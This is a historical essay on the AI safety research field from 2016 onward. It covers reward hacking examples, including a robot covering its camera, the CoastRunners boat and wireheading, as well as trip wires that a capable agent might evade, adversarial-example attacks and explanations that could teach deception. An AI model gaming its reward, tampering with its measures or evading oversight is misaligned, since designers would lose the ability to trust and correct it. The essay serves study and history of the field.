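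Soon after the paper came out, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), Amodei placed it in a "middle space" between the scattered technical literature and the far-future warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he said that those warnings hadn't seemed "actionable" and relied on assumptions that nobody discussed. He was equally dissatisfied with his machine-learning colleagues, who mostly took AI safety to be a fear that machines would "malevolently rise up and attack their creators".

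Olah made the same case to the public in his launch post. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was "essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research".

### Sorting accidents by cause

The paper is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They list deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness as related subjects but leave them to others. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrate each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

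| Cause | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers, because it can't keep asking who owns what |
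| Bad behaviour during learning | Safe exploration | Try out a new mopping strategy on an electrical outlet |
| Bad behaviour during learning | Distributional shift | Use methods from a factory floor in an office |

Sorting the problems by cause helps researchers see where to look for a remedy. A robot with the wrong objective will do harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Changing the objective won't help if it is already right and the robot has never encountered an electrical outlet.

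The sorting also does not depend on how capable the system is. Amodei told Wiblin that this was deliberate, because a weak program playing a video game and a machine far beyond human ability can go wrong for the same reason. A researcher could therefore work on any of the five problems without a view about superintelligence.

One weakness is that real accidents seldom have a single technical cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real-world cases and looked for what existing frameworks don't adequately address in each. Amodei's favourite example of distributional shift was Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. He blamed training pictures that mostly showed white people and an algorithm that gave no warning when images differed from those it was trained on. That is a fair technical diagnosis, but it leaves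 out the people who chose the pictures and decided that the product was ready.

### Side effects

Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will break it to save a second. Its designers can penalize breaking vases, but the room also has walls, sockets and furniture, and they can't list everything the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

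The simplest penalty measures how much the room has changed from its starting state. For example, the robot might lose one point for every object, other than the box, that is no longer where it was. It would then steer around the vase. But when an office worker puts on her coat to go home, the coat moves too, so the robot has a reason to stop her. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. The robot then loses no points for the coat, which would have gone anyway, but still loses points if it breaks the vase.

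Even this has problems, because standing still can be dangerous when a robot is halfway through lifting something heavy. The result also depends on how the software describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as a constant feature or as an endless series of changes.

Another idea was to penalise influence, so that the robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it didn't plan to spill any. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, the amount of control, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions has over its future situation. A button that the agent can press or leave alone gives it two options, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. But it is one bit whether the button controls a desk lamp or the electricity of a million homes, so empowerment doesn't reflect the size of the effect. An agent with this penalty might also smash a vase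 now to remove the option of smashing it later.

As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed a toy world in which an agent has to push a block past a set of vases. The vases would stand in different places in every episode, and nobody would tell the agent to avoid them. The experiment would test whether a general penalty on impact was enough to teach the agent to go around them.

### Reward hacking

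The cleaning robot shows how hard it is to write a reward that can't be gamed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has ten messes, and the robot takes five steps to clean each one and works for 100 steps. Its designers give it one point for every step on which its camera detects no mess. If it cleans the office, which takes 50 steps, it gets 50 points for the remaining 50. If it spends its first step covering the camera instead, it gets 99 points.

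The designers could instead give the robot ten points for each mess it cleans. Covering the camera would then earn nothing, because a blind robot can't find messes. But after cleaning the office, the robot can tip over a bin in one step and clean up the mess in five. Repeating this eight times before the end raises its total from 100 points to 180.

Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, for example by using whichever is lowest. In the illustration, this defeats both tricks, but the robot finds a third.

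| Behaviour | Points for seeing no mess | Points for cleaning | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all ten messes and stop | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Cover the camera at once | **99** | 0 | 0 |
| Clean all ten, then make and clean eight more | 2 | **180** | 2 |
| Clean seven, then cover the camera | 64 | 70 | **64** |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers capping the reward. If the camera reward is capped at 50 points, covering the camera earns as much as cleaning, so the robot still has no reason to clean.

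Amodei and colleagues argued that these tricks have general causes, which makes them a subject for research and not just a matter of careless design. One cause is that an agent usually observes its goal through imperfect sensors, such as the robot's camera. Another is Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it could simply pour the bleach down the drain.

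The most serious cause, which Karnofsky had described in May, is that an agent free to act in the world might tamper with whatever measures its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues wrote that this tampering, known as wireheading, seemed particularly difficult to avoid.

Their proposed experiment built on the delusion box, a device from a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent distort what it perceives. Standard reinforcement-learning agents use it to make their reward look high instead of achieving anything in the outside world. Amodei and colleagues wanted more realistic versions, such as a detailed physics simulation in which the agent could bend the light in front of its camera. Researchers could then look for training methods that kept the agent working on the outside world.

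Mathematicians could work on the problem too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, examines when a substitute reward is safe, meaning that an agent can never score better on it while doing worse on the true one. If the agent may mix its actions at random in any proportions, a substitute that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward can be safe only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so gives the agent nothing to aim for. If the agent has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from, useful safe substitutes exist.

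### The boat that never finished

Six months after the paper, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, described a real example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

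The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. According to Clark and Amodei, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

This was the same kind of failure as the virtual bicycle of the 1990s. DeepMind (2020) explained it as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some points on the way to its goal. Such points can change which behaviour is best unless the agent loses them when it moves back, as in the corrected bicycle reward. The boat lost no points when it circled back to hit the same three targets again.

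So specialists learned little new from the boat. It was useful as evidence because nobody had built it to make a point about safety. Ring and Orseau had designed their box to tempt an agent, whereas OpenAI's researchers had taken an existing game and made a reasonable but wrong assumption about its scoring.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies: letting the agent imitate human players, having people judge its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They noted that the last could backfire, because an agent that learned from racing games that driving off the road has minor consequences might apply that lesson where the consequences are serious.

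### Oversight on a budget

Sometimes designers can recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. A cleaning robot could ask everyone in the building about every object it found. Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum in Conn's podcast that such a robot would never throw away anything valuable, but nobody would want it. The robot has to learn from a few answers what people would say about everything else, and the differences can be subtle. For example, it should throw away a concert ticket only after the concert.

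Amodei and colleagues turned this into a precise task called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but the researchers score it on all of them, so it has to find signals that are easier to observe and predict the reward, and learn when to trust them. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is a rougher guide that takes no effort to check. Hiding dirt under the rug would make visible dirt a less reliable guide, so a robot that depends on it has some reason not to hide any.

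The experiment they proposed is the easiest in the paper to carry out. It uses a standard student exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They suggested giving the reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes and measuring whether the program learns nearly as fast as it does with a reward in every episode. After that, a program might learn an Atari game by requesting its score at a few well-chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up.

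They also proposed a hierarchy in which one agent sets tasks for others and rewards them for finishing. They noted in a footnote that the lower agents might follow the letter of their instructions without serving the top agent's real goals, which is the same problem people have with the top agent.

### Exploring safely

An agent that always does what currently looks best may never discover anything better, so reinforcement learning usually includes some exploration, often by choosing actions at random. The worst outcome in an Atari game is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers may crash and never fly again.

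Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works if they can foresee everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. One general method is to change what the agent tries to maximise. Suppose a safe action always earns 10 points, while a risky one earns 20 points 99 per cent of the time and loses 500 the rest of the time. The risky action averages 14.8 points (0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500), but an agent that judges actions by their worst outcome will choose the safe one. Another method is to let the agent experiment freely wherever mistakes are recoverable, such as when a drone is high enough for someone to rescue it.

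Researchers had studied this problem more than any of the others, so the paper mostly summarises their work. Deep learning was the new element in 2016, since nobody had yet tried the risk-based methods with deep neural networks.

The proposed experiment was a suite of toy environments with many kinds of trap that a clever agent could predict and avoid. DeepMind built something close to it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented small environments that covered safe exploration, side effects and reward hacking, among other problems. Some of them score the agent both on a reward it can see and on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. With some tuning, two standard agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the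 difference, but the hidden measure gave other researchers a score they could try to improve.

### Unfamiliar data

The speech recognisers that did badly on noisy recordings also tended to report high confidence in their mistakes. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that either performs well on unfamiliar data or detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request help.

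Statisticians already had a method for part of this. In another invented example, 90 per cent of the training recordings are quiet and 10 per cent noisy, and the recogniser gets 4 per cent of words wrong in quiet and 30 per cent in noise. Its overall error rate on such recordings is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 per cent.

If half the recordings are noisy once the product is on sale, the error rate rises to

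0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 30 = 17 per cent.

An engineer who knows both mixtures can predict this without new transcripts by counting each noisy training recording 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each quiet one 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 times.

The method is unreliable when the two mixtures are very different. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, each noisy recording would count 500 times, and the estimate would depend on a few recordings. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in the new setting. Nobody can check this without labelled data from that setting, so the system may fail without warning.

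Amodei and colleagues proposed training a leading speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence stayed accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcripts got worse. If it assigned 70 per cent confidence to a set of words, about 70 per cent of them should be correct. They noted the obvious practical value of reliable confidence estimates, which gave speech researchers with no interest in AI risk a reason to try the experiment.

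### Where the problems came from

The paper's five problems thus have very different histories. The table gives earlier versions of each. Some come from works that Amodei and colleagues cite, and others are parallels they don't mention, such as Omohundro's chess robot.

| Problem | Earlier version in writing on AI risk | Earlier version in ordinary research |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Stuart Armstrong's "low impact agents" (2012) | Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules (1994) |
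| Reward hacking | Omohundro's robot that inflates its count of games won (2007) | The circling bicycle (1990s); feedback loops in advertising software |
| Scalable oversight | Paul Christiano's blog posts on controlling AI (2015) | Robots that learn rewards from human feedback (2014) |
| Safe exploration | None cited | A large literature, with a survey in 2015 |
| Distributional shift | MIRI's example of a machine that mistakes dolls for happy people (2014) | Statistics, econometrics and research on detecting anomalies |

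Amodei made a similar distinction when he told Wiblin that the first three were "classical" AI safety problems, in which a system ends up with the wrong goal, and that distributional shift was more technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that reward hacking and side effects had been studied less than the two learning problems, and that research on reward hacking had been mainly theoretical. The experiments for reward hacking and side effects were therefore the paper's most original contribution.

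### Creation or translation?

Roytburg and Miller favour the view that the paper translated an existing worry for people who had ignored it, rather than creating a research subject. They connect side effects with Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

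The paper's authors wrote and said things that are good evidence that it translated existing concerns about AI into machine-learning terms. The paper acknowledges that informal writing on AI safety by two of them, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". Steinhardt's 2015 essay is titled *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Amodei told Baum in Conn's podcast that when he tried to work out what someone like Bostrom was talking about, he arrived at these same problems in a system more powerful than people. He described to Wiblin an "explicit strategy" of finding problems with both a short-term and a long-term form, so that researchers could work on the short-term form and update their methods as systems improved.

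But besides translating, the paper presented subjects that researchers already worked on, such as anomalies and robot helicopters, as part of AI safety. Safe exploration and distributional shift had large literatures of their own that owed nothing to Bostrom. Of the paper's 170 references, only 11 are cited in the passage on what it calls the "futurist community", which includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Even a generous count of works from people concerned about AI risk comes to fewer than 30. Counting references is a crude test, though, since a review of an old subject always cites more papers than an introduction to a new one.

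The translation into machine-learning terms also left out much of Bostrom's argument, so a reader could agree with the whole paper and still think Bostrom was wrong. His argument depends on machines that resist correction and gather resources, but the paper mentions the shutdown problem only briefly and doesn't discuss a machine that takes over the world. It comes closest to discussing deception in a remark about trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an agent's attempts to cheat. The remark includes the caveat that a sufficiently capable agent might notice the trip wire and avoid it while still cheating in less obvious ways.

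### "Almost a kind of political project"

That breadth was partly tactical. In the co-founders' conversation that Anthropic released, Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said many people did not take safety seriously at the time. The aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. The six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, to build support for publishing the paper.

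He was speaking informally, long after the event, among friends who had benefited from the field's success. But his account fits the paper's acknowledgements, which thank senior figures in deep learning such as Jeff Dean and Ilya Sutskever. They also include Armstrong's Oxford colleague Toby Ord, and David Krueger, who had argued about AI risk with his group in Montreal.

Olah's account fits poorly with the simplest problems-first explanation, in which researchers find workable problems and then start to worry. At least some of these authors were already worried and chose problems that would win over their colleagues. But they could do this only because suitable problems existed, and deep learning had made several of them easier to demonstrate. Amodei had encountered one in his own speech recognisers.

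The selection also addressed a doubt among machine-learning researchers. OpenAI's launch post conceded that many of the problems were "not new" and said that many researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. A year later, Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought the issues were worth thinking about, but many didn't know whether anyone could work on them yet. OpenAI had money, and Musk and Altman had founded it partly out of concern about AI, but only three or four of its roughly 55 people were doing technical safety work.

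Concrete results did not persuade everyone either. Some colleagues told Amodei they now understood what he meant by safety research. Others said it was just machine learning and they couldn't see how it applied to much more advanced systems. He accepted that they might be right. In jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for someone with no long-term concerns, because practical use keeps it grounded and lets researchers test their ideas. He thought companies would still do too little of it because most of the benefit comes later.

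Olah himself judged the five problems more harshly than most critics have. He said the list "hasn't held up that well" and that these were "not really the right problems", although he still thought the paper had been important in building agreement that the subject was real. If he is right, researchers could unite around problems they could work on even if those weren't the most important ones.

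## 2016 to 2019: separate lines of research under one name

By 2019 the label "AI safety" covered research on tricking image classifiers, making pictures of what a neural network had learned, and training simulated robots by asking someone which of two video clips looked better. These lines of research had begun separately, and concern about AI risk played a different part in each.

### Adversarial examples

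In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could fool every image classifier they studied. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a particular wrong answer. AlexNet labelled a series of their altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly see the changes. The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples.

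Random noise has a much weaker effect. When handwritten digits were so noisy that people could barely read them, the network still classified about half correctly. It classified none correctly when the changes were chosen to fool it, even though those changes were roughly a sixteenth as large. Pictures altered to fool one network also often fooled a second one that had a different number of layers or had been trained on different pictures, so the fault wasn't limited to one network.

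The search was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a method that needs a single step. Training normally works out how the network's error would change if each of its adjustable values changed slightly, and then moves those values to reduce the error. Goodfellow and colleagues left the network alone and applied the same calculation to the numbers that make up the picture, moving them to increase the error:

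new picture = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's values and J the error. ∇ₓJ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and ε sets the size of the change. Suppose three numbers in a picture are 0.500, 0.200 and 0.800, with slopes of 0.3, −0.02 and 0.5. If ε is 0.007, the numbers become 0.507, 0.193 and 0.807. All three change by 0.007, even the second, whose slope is close to zero.

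Goodfellow and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier, with ε set to match the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. The network's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Later reviews, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprinted the illustration of this result.

Their explanation was that tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "panda". If there are n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, the method can shift the score by εmn. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. With an invented average weight of 0.01, the shift is

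0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5,

which is enough to turn a score of 5 into −5.5. In a picture of only 100 numbers, the shift would be 0.007. Random noise does little because its pushes in one direction mostly cancel its pushes in the other. Real networks are more complicated than this, but engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

The method also made a defence computationally practical. Using a much larger ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got one kind of network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered digits. Training such a network on altered digits as well as ordinary ones cut the figure to 17.9 per cent. The network trained this way was still overconfident, averaging 81.4 per cent confidence when it was wrong.

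The researchers gave ordinary scientific reasons for this work. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks learn, and thought that training on altered pictures might make them more accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did, reducing the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. Both papers came out before the Puerto Rico conference, and most of their authors worked at Google. Adversarial examples would almost certainly have become a research subject without Bostrom's book or philanthropic funding.

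The connection with AI risk came later. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's work, Dewey (2017) used the panda to illustrate how a system can fail to do what its makers intend, but warned that it was "not a full picture" of the problem. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covered adversarial attacks, verification and interpretability together. Researchers went on to build physical objects that classifiers mislabel, including a toy turtle that one network classified as a rifle, and in the 2020s they looked for strings of text that bypass chatbots' safety training.

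### Looking inside networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested an older method of interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. A network consists of many units, each of which turns its inputs into a single number. To find out what a unit does, researchers would show the network many pictures and look at the ones that produced the unit's highest numbers. For one unit in a digit-reading network, those pictures shared a straight diagonal stroke.

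When Szegedy and colleagues tried random mixtures of units, the resulting sets of pictures seemed just as meaningful as those for single units, so a meaningful set may not reveal anything particular about the unit. They concluded that inspecting single units had so far had "relatively little utility beyond confirming certain intuitions".

Chris Olah and others at Google worked on a related technique, feature visualisation, which generates a picture instead of choosing one. It begins with random noise and changes it repeatedly to increase a unit's response:

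x ← x + α∇ₓr(x),

where r(x) is the response to picture x and α is a small step. The calculation is much like the one that produces adversarial examples, except that it increases a unit's response instead of the network's error. That similarity causes trouble, because the simplest version tends to produce patterns that excite the unit but look like static to a person. Much of the work went into steering the process towards recognisable pictures.

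A separate group of researchers wanted to explain individual decisions. Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguish transparency, which means inspecting a system's inner workings, from explainability, which means showing what its decisions depend on, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. For instance, a bank customer whose loan application fails might want to know which few details would have changed the answer. In August 2016, DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI for military operators and intelligence analysts, who needed to know when to rely on a machine's advice. *Concrete Problems* is unlikely to have prompted the programme, because it had appeared only a few weeks earlier and a government programme takes longer than that to prepare.

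People worried about AI risk were also interested in interpretability. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, a series of talks and workshops held in Berkeley from late May to mid-June 2016, spent its first week on transparency. The programme cited "striking advances" that machine-learning researchers had already made. Karnofsky's list of promising problems that May also included making machine learning easier to understand, though interpretability was not one of the five problems in Amodei and Olah's paper.

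Research on explaining decisions would have existed anyway, because armies, banks and engineers looking for faults all had reasons to want it. It is less clear what would have happened to the more ambitious attempt to understand everything a network does. Someone who fears that a machine could hide a dangerous goal might need to know the purpose of every unit, which is more than a customer asking about one decision needs. Olah had been discussing AI risk with Open Philanthropy since 2015, and Google paid his salary, so the arguments about risk may have mattered more to this branch than the grants did. Without those arguments, it would probably have grown more slowly. Olah later took the work to Anthropic, where he and his colleagues applied it to language models.

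### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Most people can recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a reward function for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a network learn the reward from people's judgements instead. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
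2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour the person chooses.

The predictor assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for clip A add up to R(A) and those for clip B to R(B), the estimated probability that the person prefers A is

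P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Suppose A totals 3 and B totals 1. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is then e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88 per cent. Training penalises the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B, so a surprising answer changes the predictor much more than an expected one. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely each is to win. Since people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the probability of choosing A from 88 to 84 per cent.

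The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. For most of the other tasks, they paid contractors who knew nothing about the method to make the comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. An agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

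Reward hacking returned when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The predictor then captured only part of what people wanted, and one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Asking for more comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed prevented this. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

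Concern about AI risk influenced this line of research more than the other two. Christiano and colleagues said their work addressed worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Christiano and Amodei had helped write *Concrete Problems*, which called for research on ways for people to oversee AI systems with less effort. Their co-author on the human-feedback paper, Shane Legg of DeepMind, had been on the panel in Puerto Rico about the intelligence explosion.

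But they also listed more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings, rankings or preferences, and said that their basic approach was the same as one from 2012. Their contribution was making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. They also gave the practical motive that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where somebody could specify the reward. Without the arguments about AI risk, other people would probably still have combined the old idea with deep learning before long, but at a later date.

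Philanthropy contributed less directly. Open Philanthropy had recently given OpenAI $30 million, but Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was neither funding the collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind nor directly involved in it. OpenAI and other companies later used versions of the method to turn language models into chat assistants.

### The first workshops

David Krueger, who was starting his doctorate around this time, says *Concrete Problems* and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference gave the subject "some legitimacy" in 2016. He doesn't name the workshop, but it was probably Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016.

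The workshop took place two days after *Concrete Problems* appeared, but it can't have been a response to it. *CfP*, the call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016), had announced the workshop on 5 April and set a deadline of 1 May, so anyone who submitted on time did so before the agenda was published. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, organised the workshop with others including Tom Dietterich, who held a Future of Life Institute grant, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, both researchers at MIRI. People already concerned about AI risk were creating places to publish while they were writing the list of problems.

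In the call, the organisers asked how a system could cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, how it could adapt to large changes, and how people could monitor it and step in when something went wrong. Their examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. They wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase that echoes the 2015 open letter, but they did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

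A second workshop with the same title took place at NeurIPS in Barcelona that December. The new call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016, *CfP*) added the question of how a system could learn what people value, and acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy and CSER. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* says the workshop had 29 papers and aimed to "embed safety in the wider field". Brian Christian remembers people at this conference getting perplexed looks when they said they worked on safety. The conference did include a safety workshop, though its title might not have made the subject clear to someone glancing at the programme.

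The workshop returned to ICML in 2017, as ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records. By 2019 organisers were willing to put "safe" in the title. The Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, invited specialists in reinforcement learning, verification, value alignment, fairness, privacy and security. It sorted their problems into three groups:

- Specification means defining what the system is for, which includes learning from human feedback.
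- Robustness means withstanding disturbances such as adversarial examples.
- Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system, which includes interpretability.

The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) puts attendance at the workshop at about 100 people. But the older research communities remained distinct from the new one. That June, ICML (2019) held a separate workshop on uncertainty and robustness, citing the needs of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the reason to study the subject.

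### Polite indifference

Krueger noticed that the open mockery had mostly stopped by 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would reply that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they worried about the danger themselves, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

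In Krueger's account, researchers had accepted AI safety as something a colleague could work on, like any other speculative topic, but most still thought powerful AI was too distant to worry about. He says he still doesn't really understand why they showed so little interest in the danger. He was hoping for much more than tolerance, which may have made them seem more indifferent than they were, and he reconstructed the conversations he reports.

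Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, was more optimistic. In his 2017 talk he said that finding common ground with AI researchers had been "easier than expected". He said that academics at a workshop for the foundation's current and potential grantees "quickly jumped on board" with the alignment problem and explored ideas close to their previous work. He also reported that views on how hard alignment would be varied widely, with most researchers somewhere between complacency and alarm.

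Dewey was meeting people who had received his employer's money or hoped to, while Krueger was talking to whoever happened to be at a conference. But their accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Dewey described an overlap between the research academics thought they could do productively and the research the foundation thought important. An academic could work in that overlap without sharing the foundation's fears.

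Later testimony suggests that some researchers were still accepting safety research without accepting the danger into the 2020s. In 2021 the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt published a new list of safety problems for academics. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that many of these readers would not have welcomed a thorough treatment of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Carlini was already a leading figure in adversarial attacks, one of the main branches of safety research, before he became worried about the future of AI. He wrote in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in 2025 that he was now worried but had not been five years earlier.

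### How much did the popular topics bear on catastrophe?

Critch and Krueger wrote their 2020 review partly to address this silence. They said in the preface that they knew MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems* well, but knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed AI's threat to human existence at length. One reason they gave was that most relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers use to explain it concretely. Another was that sensational press coverage put academics off.

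"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" examined 29 research directions and asked how each could help prevent human extinction. It focused on the danger of "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. Such a system would not need to be superintelligent. Like a virus that kills an animal, it might copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene.

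The review covered all three popular topics, but Critch and Krueger attached warnings to them. Interpretability could reveal a dangerous system before anyone released it, but it could also help engineers build more complex systems, which the same tools might be unable to inspect. Training a system to give explanations that people found convincing could teach it to deceive them. Methods of learning people's preferences might not capture enough detail to direct a very powerful system safely. More generally, a technique that worked on existing systems but failed on stronger ones could give a false sense of security.

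They declined to rank the 29 directions, but Critch ranked broader areas of research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* in November 2020. He scored how much new work in each area would help humanity survive, and how neglected the area was, on a scale he called entirely subjective. The table gives some of his scores out of ten.

| Area | Help with survival | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
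|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Theory of agents, as at MIRI | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Two of the areas that had become popular got the lowest possible score for usefulness above zero. Critch thought that companies would work on robustness anyway because they can't sell unreliable products, although he gave the AI safety movement some credit for the attention it now received in reinforcement learning. He also objected that most alignment research concerned one person and one machine, whereas the world would contain a great many of both. He illustrated the problem of numbers with an operation that AI systems perform a million times. Even if each operation has a 99.99994 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance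 that all of them do is only

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 55 per cent.

By Critch's scores, some of the topics that gained standing did little about the danger that had motivated many of the field's founders. But the scores depend on his view of where the danger lies and on what he expected companies to do without encouragement. Someone who expects the first catastrophe to come from a single system with the wrong goal would rate preference learning much higher. Dewey, for example, called the research behind the backflip "a really promising research direction".

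## 2020 to 2026: language models make alignment a practical problem

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable values and learned by predicting the next word on pages from the internet. A network that learns to do this well picks up a lot of knowledge, but it uses that knowledge to continue a page. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", the line may look like part of a quiz, and a good prediction for the next line is "What is the capital of Spain?"

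OpenAI's Jan Leike gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user wanted the Moon landing explained to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Users could get better answers by wording their prompts carefully, but Krueger remembers that this took expertise. OpenAI was therefore selling a capable system that many customers could not easily use. Those customers were now running into the gap between what designers want and what training rewards, which Amodei and Olah had needed an imaginary cleaning robot to explain in 2016.

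### InstructGPT

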